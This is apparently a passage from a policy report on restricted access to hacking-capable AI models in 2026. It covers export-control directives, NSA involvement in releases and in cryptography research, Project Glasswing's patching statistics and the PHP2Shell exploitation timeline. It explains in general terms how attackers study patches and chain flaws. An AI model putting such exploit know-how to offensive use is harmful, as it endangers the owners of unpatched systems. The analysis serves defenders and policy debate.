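Mayer Brown finds two legal grounds in the first letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The models' reported hacking abilities give the second ground some factual support. But Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using either ground to require a licence for every foreign person.

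It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the weights stay on the developer's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that remote use of cloud software is not an export unless it transfers technology or source code. Congress has been considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think it lacks that power now. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority. Lifting the controls did not settle these questions.

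The department often sends private letters of this kind to chip exporters, usually about specific buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Secrecy does less harm in those cases, because the exporter only needs to know which sale to stop. After 12 June every AI developer needed to know what sort of jailbreak would lead the government to close a model, but the government had published neither the letter nor its reasons.

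Some observers suspected that the government wanted to punish Anthropic. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models, after it sought to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance from a Pentagon contract. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk. The motive remains unclear from the public evidence. Two weeks after its order to Anthropic, the government also held back OpenAI's next model, which suggests a broader worry about hacking, but it did so by request rather than by order.

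### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company says that it began with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and that it had told the government who they were.

The evidence that officials approved individual customers comes mainly from the press. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that customers needed government clearance and that OpenAI said it shared names with the government, which gave feedback. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, citing The Information, describes case-by-case approval and traces the concerns to the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology. These accounts are consistent, so approval was probably required,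 even though OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary. Roytburg and Nolan do not mention any customer that the government turned down.

The administration reportedly wanted US intelligence agencies to identify threats before criminals or hostile governments could use the models. After technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives, the White House cleared a general release for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026).

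The delay lasted only thirteen days, but it covered the two cheaper models in the preview, Terra and Luna, as well as Sol, the most capable and most dangerous. OpenAI described Terra as about as good as GPT-5.5, which was already public, at half the price. Holding back Terra can therefore have reduced the risk only a little, mainly by keeping attackers' costs up. Even Sol had not reached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI calls critical. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete one by itself. OpenAI objected that this kind of process keeps the best tools from defenders and foreign partners, and said it should not become the long-term default.

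Government involvement continued after July. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and occasionally slows their release, which he compares to a secret regulatory regime. He says the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, but he does not name them, so they may include the cases from June. VandeHei considers the government's approach smart and proactive, and notes that no other federal agency has the skill and staff to test the top models. The lack of an alternative is a good reason to involve the NSA, but a weak one for hiding its role. The agency could keep its tests classified and still publish how many models it had delayed and for how long.

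### The dispute over cryptography research

By December the government was also trying to influence what developers could research. Cryptography protects messages and payments with mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics now in use while testing unreleased models. They had already told the government. On 2 December the NSA called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. The weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, and the companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. VandeHei reports that the labs have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

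The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. Neither the NSA nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied this by the next day, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, and says it is unclear whether every lab agreed. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work.

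The joint statement does not mention a pause. The companies say they have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their best models and withheld their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. But they defend continued testing, which appears to confirm that the tests are still going on, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (Khaleej Times, 2026).

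Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing a dangerous result while defenders prepare, but she opposes slowing the research itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She argues that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies, and that people trust a cryptographic system because many experts have tried and failed to break it. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on the company's success.

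Two companies found weaknesses independently, which supports her first point, since a third could do the same. However, both have unusually strong models, so rivals may need months or years to catch up, and a pause could be useful in that time. Replacing cryptography takes longer than patching a program. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing it in their own systems in the first half of 2027, and many other organisations will probably take longer. If no practical attack exists before then, nobody can steal one. During a pause, however, defenders learn less about which systems to replace first.

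Both sides want to keep the findings secret and limit who can see them, but they disagree about whether research should stop at all and how much control the NSA should have over it. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it could benefit from keeping a weakness secret and unrepaired. In this case it has publicly called for the affected systems to be replaced, which is evidence against that motive. But if only the NSA could see the research, outsiders couldn't check whether it was hiding weaknesses in future.

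Anthropic's earlier discoveries suggest open publication as an alternative. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* reports that the attack cut the estimated effort of breaking HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million, and that the designers withdrew the scheme the next day. No live system was affected, so publishing the weakness did little harm.

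In November Anthropic had theoretical results on lattices, the mathematics behind several post-quantum standards. It showed them to outside cryptographers two weeks before publication. On the day the results came out, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gave the public an independent judgement that the new attack needs far more computing against the current standards than known attacks do.

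The weaknesses reported in December affect systems in use, so publishing the methods now would be reckless. But a few independent cryptographers could examine the methods under a secrecy agreement and report how urgent the danger is. At least one ally seems to know the details already, because the technical director of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has called the discovery new and valid, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*.

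### Incumbents, small defenders and the profits of scarcity

Early access favours companies that are already large. A security company among Glasswing's launch partners could improve its products while smaller competitors waited. The best defence of Anthropic's choice of partners is that their repairs reach many people. That argument works for a company repairing its own widely used code, but less well for one that mainly gains a better product to sell.

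Published criteria would let applicants see what they lacked and help outsiders notice favouritism. Anthropic and OpenAI now publish much of what they ask of applicants, but the government published no criteria for its approvals in June. An appeal to someone who did not make the original decision would help some honest new firms that the criteria themselves shut out. Developers could also require early users to share their findings, as Anthropic did, and set an end date for any exclusive access.

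Cost is a further problem for small defenders. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models. They want the government to negotiate access agreements that also cover cheaper models and include operators of critical infrastructure. The June order gives officials a basis for this by naming rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. But it does not guarantee any of them access to a model, and the phrase "where appropriate" leaves officials free to do very little.

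The developers also profit from deciding who gets access, because a scarce model can sell for a high price and attract investors. A funding round had valued Anthropic at $965 billion by June, and by September both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). But they also lose sales by restricting access, and the June directive showed that frightening claims about a model can lead a government to shut it down. In September OpenAI said its new Astra model had reached the critical level for hacking. It limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers and planned to release the rest broadly.

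An outside body, such as the neutral board researchers proposed in 2021, could choose early recipients instead of the developer. This would remove the temptation to favor good customers, but the body's members would need to work fast and keep secrets. A less drastic option is to require developers to report how many applicants they accept and refuse, by size and country, and to charge everyone the same price.

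### Allies and sudden withdrawals

The June directive applied equally to a British hospital and a Russian spy agency. It also excluded the UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before release. On 22 June, while the controls were in force, the Five Eyes agencies urged executives to use AI deliberately to strengthen their defences, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. Citizens of four of the five countries could not legally use the two models most relevant to that advice. Excluding them can also hurt Americans, because American companies run software that people abroad maintain.

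A supporter of the controls could answer that each foreign user adds a route for theft, and that the US government cannot supervise organisations abroad as closely as those at home. These concerns justify vetting foreign organisations, but not banning them all. The letter of 26 June showed that the government could exempt named partners and their foreign staff. It could do the same for allied governments and the operators of essential services in their countries. Glasswing has grown to include NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, so Anthropic at least considers such access workable.

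Sudden withdrawal of a model harms even the customers that a government or developer has approved. A team that has built its defences around one model may lose it without warning, as Mythos 5's users did on a Friday evening. Those users could still use Anthropic's older models, and a backup like Hugging Face's would protect them further. But governments sometimes need to act that fast, because a serious jailbreak can spread within hours.

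Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wants a transparent, fair process, set out by law and based on technical facts, with the same rules for every developer. Critics such as David Sacks have accused the company of using fear to obtain regulation that suits it, and complicated rules would indeed be easier for a rich company to follow. Limiting the rules to models above a set level of hacking ability would spare most smaller developers.

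Such a statute could let officials suspend a model immediately but require them to give written reasons within a few days and submit any secret evidence to a judge. CAISI could meanwhile test whether the reported jailbreak gives users anything that other models do not. The suspension would end automatically after perhaps two weeks unless the government persuaded the judge to extend it. Vetted defenders could keep their access throughout, unless they were the source of the danger. Just Security warns that without broader safety rules the Commerce Department may have no tool except private, one-off directives. The government can therefore still intervene in release decisions without a statute, but developers and defenders learn the rules only when a directive arrives.

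## From flaws found to fixes installed: what early access achieved

Early access protects people only if someone fixes the flaws that early users find and the owners of the affected computers install the fixes. Within Project Glasswing, outsiders can follow this process best in Anthropic's own scan of open-source software, because Anthropic has published counts for each stage.

### The open-source scan, stage by stage

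By 22 May 2026 Anthropic had run Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model produced 23,019 candidates, or suspected vulnerabilities. An update from Anthropic that day shows how many got through each later stage ("serious" means a rating of high or critical):

| Stage | Number | Why the number falls |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates of any severity | 23,019 | |
| Serious, according to the model | 6,202 | The model rated the other 16,817 medium or low |
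| Checked by people | 1,752 | Reviewers had not reached the other 4,450 |
| Real | 1,587 | 165 were false alarms |
| Real and serious | 1,094 | 493 were less serious than the model thought |

More of the serious candidates stalled waiting to be checked than at any other stage. Six outside security firms do nearly all the checking. They reproduce each flaw and judge its severity, and someone then has to look for an existing fix and write a detailed report for the maintainer. Mythos Preview finds candidates much faster than people can complete these steps.

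The model was better at recognising a flaw than at judging how much it mattered. Anthropic estimated that the scan would yield nearly 3,900 serious flaws, which is 62.4% of 6,202. That assumes the unchecked candidates resemble the checked ones, but they may be milder on average because Anthropic gives priority to the most serious findings. Maintainers also judge flaws more strictly than the outside firms do. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that among flaws assessed by both Claude and the maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers may want to play down flaws in their own work, but they also know better whether an attacker could reach the faulty code.

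Anthropic counted its reports to maintainers separately. It had reported 530 serious flaws, including 175 that it passed on unchecked because the maintainers had asked for them, so the 530 are not simply a subset of the 1,094. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530, or 14%.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Most reports were still early in the 90-day period before publication, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many maintainers were already overloaded with poor AI-generated reports. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote that something about the data looked fishy and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but without them outsiders could not check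 its explanation until more time had passed.

### Five months later

If the 90-day period had been the main cause, the share of patched flaws should have risen sharply by the autumn. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 flaws reported to 680 projects by 2 November. Maintainers had patched 629 of them, or 12%. That share includes flaws of every severity, so it is not directly comparable with the 14% in May, and some of the reports were recent. But Garrity's figures imply that Anthropic had reported about 2,560 flaws by late August. Even if all 629 patches were for those older reports, about three-quarters of the flaws reported by late August were still unpatched more than two months later.

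Part of the gap comes from reports of flaws that do not exist, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check. Maintainers are also unlikely to fix some confirmed flaws, for example because normal use never reaches the faulty code. Still, 629 is only 17% of the 3,635 reports that maintainers had acknowledged.

These numbers also cast doubt on Anthropic's statement in May that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. If that were true of all reported flaws, maintainers would have patched most of them by November. The average probably covers only the flaws that maintainers had already patched, which would tend to be the easy ones.

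The counts are unreliable. In late August the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, but Garrity found only 202 in the ledger that is supposed to record each one. He suspected that nobody had reviewed the ledger properly. Anthropic later discovered that many of its reports duplicated its other findings, and it lowered three of its totals in November, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). Still, only a very large correction of this kind would change the conclusion that most reported flaws remain unpatched.

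Delays in reporting cause their own problems. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. Reviewing these flaws wasted some of the reviewers' time. The fixes also show that other people, who could include attackers, were finding the same flaws while Anthropic's findings were still in the queue.

### Why companies repair their own code faster

Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That is more than two-fifths of the number patched across all 680 open-source projects by November. Firefox is open source too, but Mozilla has paid staff who know the code, can check findings themselves and decide when to release fixes.

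A volunteer maintainer receives a report of a flaw from a stranger, often among many worthless reports. They have to confirm the flaw, design a repair that doesn't break other people's programs and, for widely used software, coordinate the release with suppliers. The PHP Foundation's experience is typical. From July it published 15 vulnerabilities while dealing with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce, according to ITmedia's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026).

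These steps remain necessary even with a stronger model. In its first three weeks, Anthropic's scanning service for business customers helped them patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could use. By then, volunteers had patched only 75 of the serious flaws from the open-source scan. The comparison exaggerates the difference because the 2,100 include flaws of every severity, but Anthropic attributes the faster pace largely to the customers fixing their own code.

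Companies that run their own software can also put fixes into use without waiting for users to install them. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. When it repairs one of these systems, its customers usually have nothing to install, whereas a browser or firewall maker still has to get the update onto other people's machines.

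AI can help people fix software flaws faster, as well as find them. According to Anthropic, many of Glasswing's partners were using Mythos Preview by June to write patches and check new code before release. This saves less time if people then have to review every patch. The Hacker News cites work by 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written patches can introduce new flaws.

### What the October totals leave out

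In October Anthropic announced that Glasswing's partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic's scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these flaws had so far been rated serious. The partners' figure comes from a survey that only some of them answered, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

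The Hacker News' account of the announcement gives no number of patches for the partners' 129,000 flaws. The partners seem to have fixed many. By May, Palo Alto Networks had put out a release with over five times its usual number of patches, and Microsoft expected its own patch counts to keep growing. But a large release does not show what share of a company's known flaws remains. The best evidence on patching therefore comes from the 5,500 open-source flaws, where repair is probably slowest. We can infer little from it about the partners' flaws, where early access may have helped most.

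In late September, Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, listed 300 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic or Glasswing and found evidence that attackers had exploited two of them, or 0.67%. One was in Ghost, a publishing system for websites, and the other in Rejetto HTTP File Server, a file-sharing program. At least 180 of the 300 were rated serious.

As far as anyone had noticed, attackers had not widely abused the published flaws by September, but this count does not show that early access prevented attacks. Attackers exploit only a small share of published vulnerabilities anyway, so the rate might have been just as low without Glasswing. Two cases in 300 would fit a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 2.4% even if the 300 were a random sample. They are not, because a flaw usually gets on such a list after someone has fixed or published it. The list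 therefore omits most of the thousands of flaws that Anthropic has reported privately and nobody has patched, which are the ones an attacker with a similar model would most like to find.

The Hacker News suggests that many AI-discovered flaws may be of little use to attackers. If so, finding them early protected people less than the number of flaws found implies. But the low rate of exploitation could equally mean that defenders patched the dangerous flaws in time, or that attackers had not yet used them.

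### PHP2Shell after the leak

PHP2Shell, a pair of PHP flaws whose fix came out on 21 October, shows what can happen between finding a flaw and installing its fix. Researchers using advanced AI models found both flaws before any known attack, though neither was a Glasswing finding in the usual sense. Daniel Card, a security consultant quoted by ITPro, says a person still decided where the model should look, starting from a similar bug found in 2004.

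The repair took ten weeks partly because more ways to attack PHP emerged after the first reports on 11 August. Wiz reported one on 24 August and OpenAI reported another on 18 September. A patch for the original exploit alone would have pointed attackers to the others.

Fastly could see how quickly outsiders reacted when the embargo broke, because it screens web traffic for its customers. All times are in UTC:

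| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' reference numbers spread online |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif accidentally publishes its exploit video |
| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first scanning tool named after PHP2Shell |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes software containing the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | The PHP project releases the fix |

By the time of the official release, more than 100 internet addresses had used such tools, according to Fastly. The PHP Foundation criticised Chainguard for giving attackers a chance to study the fix, but the scanning had started almost four hours before Chainguard's release. That release may have helped later attackers without setting off the first wave.

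Cloudflare's chief executive, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (2026), reported thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the release, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and eventually millions.

Most of these attempts probably could not have worked. An attacker must not only trigger the flaw but also know how memory is laid out in the target's version. According to Christiaan Beek of the security firm Rapid7, many of the exploits in circulation were generated with AI by people who didn't know how to make them work. In about a third of the traffic that Fastly recorded from tools named after PHP2Shell, the senders described their purpose as defensive. Counts of attempts therefore measure interest in the flaw much better than they measure harm.

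Defenders could not know this at the time. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations that could not patch to take their systems offline. London's Metropolitan Police, some Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia did so. Australia's cyber security agency took down the website that carried its guidance. These shutdowns prevented people from using public services, so the incident caused harm even where no attacker got in.

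On 26 October Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* (2026) reported the first confirmed successful attack, on decoy servers run by the researcher Adel Karimi. The attackers had read part of a server's memory and used what they learned to run a command. No real victim was publicly known then, but on 23 and 24 October attackers had already used PHP2Shell to take control of 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls and a server that manages them. The security company Dream, which investigated the attacks, suspects a Chinese state group. Palo Alto's researchers confirmed its findings on 29 October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Actor Compromises US Government Network Via Chained PHP2Shell* (2026).

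To prepare, these attackers took apart the firewalls' software, measured the memory layout of nine versions and practised in a laboratory. They found about 19,000 firewalls on the internet and picked 240 vulnerable ones. Even so, only about 10% of their attempts succeeded, according to Cybernews' *China-linked hackers exploit PHP2Shell to breach US government network* (2026). Dream also found signs that they used AI tools, including Claude Code and the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi, but how much the AI contributed is unclear.

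In further attacks from 30 October, criminals or spies used PHP2Shell against Check Point security gateways, in some cases installing tools that could destroy virtual servers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026). On 19 November the PHP project fixed 18 new vulnerabilities, seven of them critical. A security firm had used AI to find one of the critical ones. All 18 need unusual settings to exploit, but so many new findings within a month suggest that defenders are still some way from finding nearly all of PHP's flaws.

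### How a patch helps attackers

Attackers study patches because a patch can reveal the flaw it fixes. Suppose a program copies a visitor's message into a space with room for 100 characters, and an update adds a line that rejects longer messages. Anyone who compares the two versions can see that the old one accepts 101 characters, and can start working out what the extra character overwrites. If the supplier publishes the program without its source code, the attacker has to reconstruct the change from machine instructions, which is slower but common. AI models make both kinds of comparison faster.

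The attacker still has to build a reliable exploit. Address randomisation, which puts a program's data in a different part of memory each time it starts, gave PHP's defenders some protection. Within two days of the fix, VulnCheck's researchers had combined the two flaws into an exploit that got past this protection, according to Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil* (2026). It is not known whether the attackers behind the firewall breaches learned from the patch, the leak or their own research.

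Some defenders had to wait longer for the fix because PHP is built into other companies' products, and each company has to adapt the fix, test it and release its own update. Palo Alto Networks published a warning on the day PHP's fix came out, but IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell erreicht Palo-Alto-Firewalls* (2026) lists updates for several firewall versions that were not due until 29 and 30 October. Until then, customers using those versions could not repair the flaw that PHP's public fix had revealed.

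Three cases from 2026 show how attacks and repairs can overlap:

| Flaw | When attackers used it | When defenders got a fix |
|---|---|---|
| PHP2Shell | An attempt on a decoy 4 days before the fix, and break-ins 2 to 3 days after it | 71 days after the first report |
| CVE-2026-0300, in Palo Alto firewalls | Attempts from 9 April, with success about a week later | From 13 May |
| Fragnesia, in the Linux operating system | Against Palo Alto firewalls on 23 and 24 October | On those firewalls, 25 November, about six months after disclosure |

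The Hacker News' *PAN-OS RCE Exploit Under Active Use Enabling Root Access and Espionage* (2026) reports that attackers were trying to exploit CVE-2026-0300 in Palo Alto Networks' software 34 days before the first fix was due. The company was already a Glasswing partner when the attempts began, so early access did not let it fix this flaw in time. However, a few weeks with a new model is very little time to search a whole range of products.

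Fragnesia gives someone who already has limited access to a machine complete control of it. The firewall attackers used it after getting in through PHP2Shell. Palo Alto said PHP2Shell was the only known way to reach Fragnesia on its products, so customers who had installed the PHP fix were safe from it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Palo Alto Fixes Fragnesia Kernel Bug Chained With PHP2Shell in Firewall Attacks* (2026). Fragnesia was already known, but it had looked harmless enough to leave unfixed for months until PHP2Shell gave attackers a way to use it.

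All three cases made the news because attackers had some success, so they are not a reliable basis for estimating the typical time to exploitation. But they show that a defender who installs every patch promptly can still be too late.

### Installing the fix

Two days after the fix, the scanning firm Censys counted more than 34.4 million vulnerable PHP installations. Four weeks after the fix, over half of the more than 50 million exposed servers still lacked the patch. If the two counts are comparable, close to a third of the machines were patched in the first two days and fewer than a fifth over the rest of the four weeks. In Landolt and colleagues' game, users install a patch at a steady rate over nine weeks, which would put the share of patched machines at 3% after two days and 46% after 29. The four-week figure is about right, but the game leaves out the early rush and the slow patching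 that followed. Publicity seems to have led attentive owners to patch quickly but had little effect on the rest.

Many of the others ran software too old for an ordinary update. The PHP project took the unusual step of providing minimal fixes for three versions it no longer supported, but about 7.7% of PHP sites still ran version 5, according to Tom's Hardware, and got no official fix.

A hosting company can install fixes for its customers. By its own account in *php2shell* (2026), the French provider OVHcloud repaired more than 6 million websites on 5,000 servers without its customers having to do anything. It wrote its own fixes for eight old PHP versions that had no official one. This example shows why the number of servers is a poor guide to the number of people who need to act. A warning to a few large hosts may protect more websites than a warning to millions of owners.

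Early warnings have to go to people who will keep them secret. Akamai argues that when a company uses its early access to break the news first, customers outside the group are left exposed for hours.

Some protections work without a patch. Palo Alto rated PHP2Shell 9.2 out of 10 on its firewalls, but 5.2 where only a single dedicated machine could reach the management page. About 0.02% of its customers' devices had that page open to the internet and were affected. In May Anthropic had recommended that defenders use safer default settings and extra login checks, because these help even when a patch arrives late. These measures do not remove an intruder who is already inside. Howard Hughes of the security firm LRQA told ITPro that owners should treat servers exposed before patching as possibly compromised.

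### What would show that early access helped

The number of flaws found doesn't show how much early access helped, because defenders might have found many of them with public models. Mozilla offers one of the few comparisons between models. It found more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as it had in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The team and product were the same, so the new model probably explains much of the increase, but Mozilla may also have searched harder or looked at different code. A fairer test would run both models on the same version with the same budget and count the flaws that only the restricted model finds.

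The next step would be to count how many of those flaws defenders repaired before attackers had a comparable model. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August. Around that time, Anthropic's dashboard listed 26,153 candidate flaws in open-source software and 421 patches. Many of the candidates were trivial, false or beyond GLM-5.3's ability to find, so the remaining danger was much smaller than the difference between the two numbers. But those 421 patches are roughly what the head start had produced for open-source software outside the partner companies by the time it ended. Mozilla had done far better, but researchers using GLM-5.3 still broke six later Firefox versions by studying fixes that had not yet reached users.

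To find out whether this reduced harm, researchers could compare how the number of successful attacks changed after GLM-5.3 became available, both for software that Glasswing scanned and for similar software that it did not. Comparing only the number of attacks in each group could mislead, because Glasswing chose important programs, which attackers also prefer, so the scanned group might suffer more attacks even if scanning helped. As an invented example, suppose successful attacks rise from 10 to 12 a month on scanned programs and from 5 to 10 on comparable unscanned ones. If attacks on the scanned programs would also have doubled without early access, it prevented about eight attacks a month. Some of those attacks may have moved to the unscanned programs, so researchers would also need to track the total across both groups.

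When more organisations qualify for early access than Anthropic can admit at once, it could choose the order by lottery. Those still waiting would then be a fair control group for those already admitted. Making a power company in immediate danger wait would be hard to justify, but a lottery would be reasonable among applicants of similar importance.

The disclosure ledger could also reveal failures. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, which is a code calculated from the full description that reveals none of its contents. When Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the code to confirm that the text has not changed. If attackers exploit a flaw that was already in the ledger but had no patch, defenders had a head start but did not complete the repair in time. The dates are the weak point because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than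 the day the hash appeared. Garrity also found that Anthropic had updated the ledger only in occasional batches. Publishing each hash on the day of discovery would let outsiders count how often attackers exploited a known flaw before it was patched.

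## Paying for and spreading defensive use

By November 2026, maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects, in large part because there were too few people to check reports and write fixes. Companies and governments have offered defenders substantial help this year, but much of it pays for more AI, which can make the shortage worse if it finds more flaws.

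### Why defenders spend too little

Whoever repairs a widely used program bears the whole cost but gets only a small part of the benefit. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 companies use the same free library and that a $50,000 audit would save each of them $200 in expected losses. The audit would save them $200,000 in total, but no single company gains enough to pay for it, and each is better off waiting for another to pay. The library's maintainer, often an unpaid volunteer, gains even less.

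*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) suggests that banks, pension funds and other large investors could help pay, because they would lose heavily if attackers undermined open-source software. A very large bank may gain enough from some repairs to fund them alone. But it would start with the programs it uses itself, which are not always the ones a hospital uses.

Hospitals and water utilities would keep more of the benefit of improving their security, but they often lack the staff to do it. They compete with banks for the same specialists, and much of their equipment is old and hard to update. According to Ee and Kraprayoon, neglecting security was tolerable while skilled attackers were scarce, but it becomes less tolerable as AI makes attacks cheaper. Security companies have little reason to build products for such a small and fragmented market. Higher pay would attract some specialists,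 but training new ones takes years.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*, Jennifer Roberts of ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency, said in 2025 that health care takes an average of 491 days to patch a vulnerability, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors. At that average pace, a hospital that began a repair on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing would finish in August 2027, almost a year after anyone could download GLM-5.3.

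### What different defenders need

Defenders differ in how much others depend on them and in how well they can use AI safely. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* recommends that developers judge applicants on both. Ee, Kraprayoon and their colleagues used these criteria in 2025 to identify three types of defender that should get help first.

Keystone defenders, such as Microsoft or a large cloud provider, are critical and capable. Low-maturity critical actors, such as hospitals and water utilities, have little capacity to adopt AI. Force multipliers, such as independent security researchers and universities, are less critical but can quickly use AI to find and fix flaws for others.

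A small water utility may depend on all three. Its office computers might run Windows, its pumps might run on 20-year-old controllers, and one employee might look after everything. Microsoft should get the strongest models early because it can repair Windows for the utility and all other users. The company can afford the models and has commercial reasons to use them, although it may still move more slowly than attackers.

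An independent researcher who might find a flaw in the pump controllers needs vetted access to a capable model and a safe place to experiment. There are many such researchers and they are hard to supervise, so a developer would probably cut off their access first if its models became much more dangerous.

The utility's one employee would get little from direct access to a model. The utility first needs more basic improvements: a complete list of its devices, a second login check for remote access, and an alarm if someone connects the office network to the pumps. In 2021, attackers got into Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, through remote access that lacked that check, and the company could have prevented this without a flaw-finding model. For flaws that need patches, the utility needs tested tools from a supplier it already uses and somebody to install them without interrupting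 the water supply.

Ee and Kraprayoon propose a government-backed programme to provide this help, modelled on the American effort to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines. Officials would first choose whom to help, either by reach (a security company that protects thousands of customers) or by consequences (a utility whose failure would endanger a city). They would also consider recovery time, since a well-protected power grid may recover within hours while a damaged water plant takes days. National laboratories would then test tools on digital twins, which are simulated copies of the utility's control systems. Finally, engineers would work inside the utility to fit the tools to its equipment. This last step is probably the most expensive per organisation, and it is the one the utility is least able to do itself.

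### Credits, cash and labour

AI companies mostly support defenders with credits, which recipients can spend only on running the company's models. Besides Glasswing's $100 million in credits, Anthropic announced a $35 million Defender Advantage Fund in August 2026, also in credits. The US government has funded prizes through DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and has set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities.

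| Subsidy | Example | Effect on the shortage of people |
|---|---|---|
| Model credits | Glasswing and the Defender Advantage Fund | Worse if recipients mainly search for flaws, better if they produce good patches |
| Cash | Anthropic's $4 million for open-source security | Better, if it pays people to check and repair |
| Prizes | DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge | Better for as long as the prizes attract specialists |
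| Shared services | Free government scans, Gold Eagle | Better if one team can do work that many organisations would repeat |
| Procurement | Government purchases of tools that pass set tests | Better only once the tools exist and work |

Anthropic's two offers of credits come to $135 million, about 34 times its $4 million in cash donations. Credits are easier for an AI company to give than cash, because running a model presumably costs the company less than it charges. Assuming an engineer costs $200,000 a year, the cash would pay for 20 engineers for one year, while Anthropic had reported flaws to 680 projects by November.

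Credits help when paid staff are available to use the results, as at Mozilla. A volunteer with the same credits would get a longer list of problems but no more time to deal with them. More than 67,000 vulnerabilities had entered the main public catalogue by mid-September, with 96,000 forecast for the full year, according to IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026). Cian Heasley, a security consultant quoted there, says that AI produces more credible-looking reports, all of which someone has to sort.

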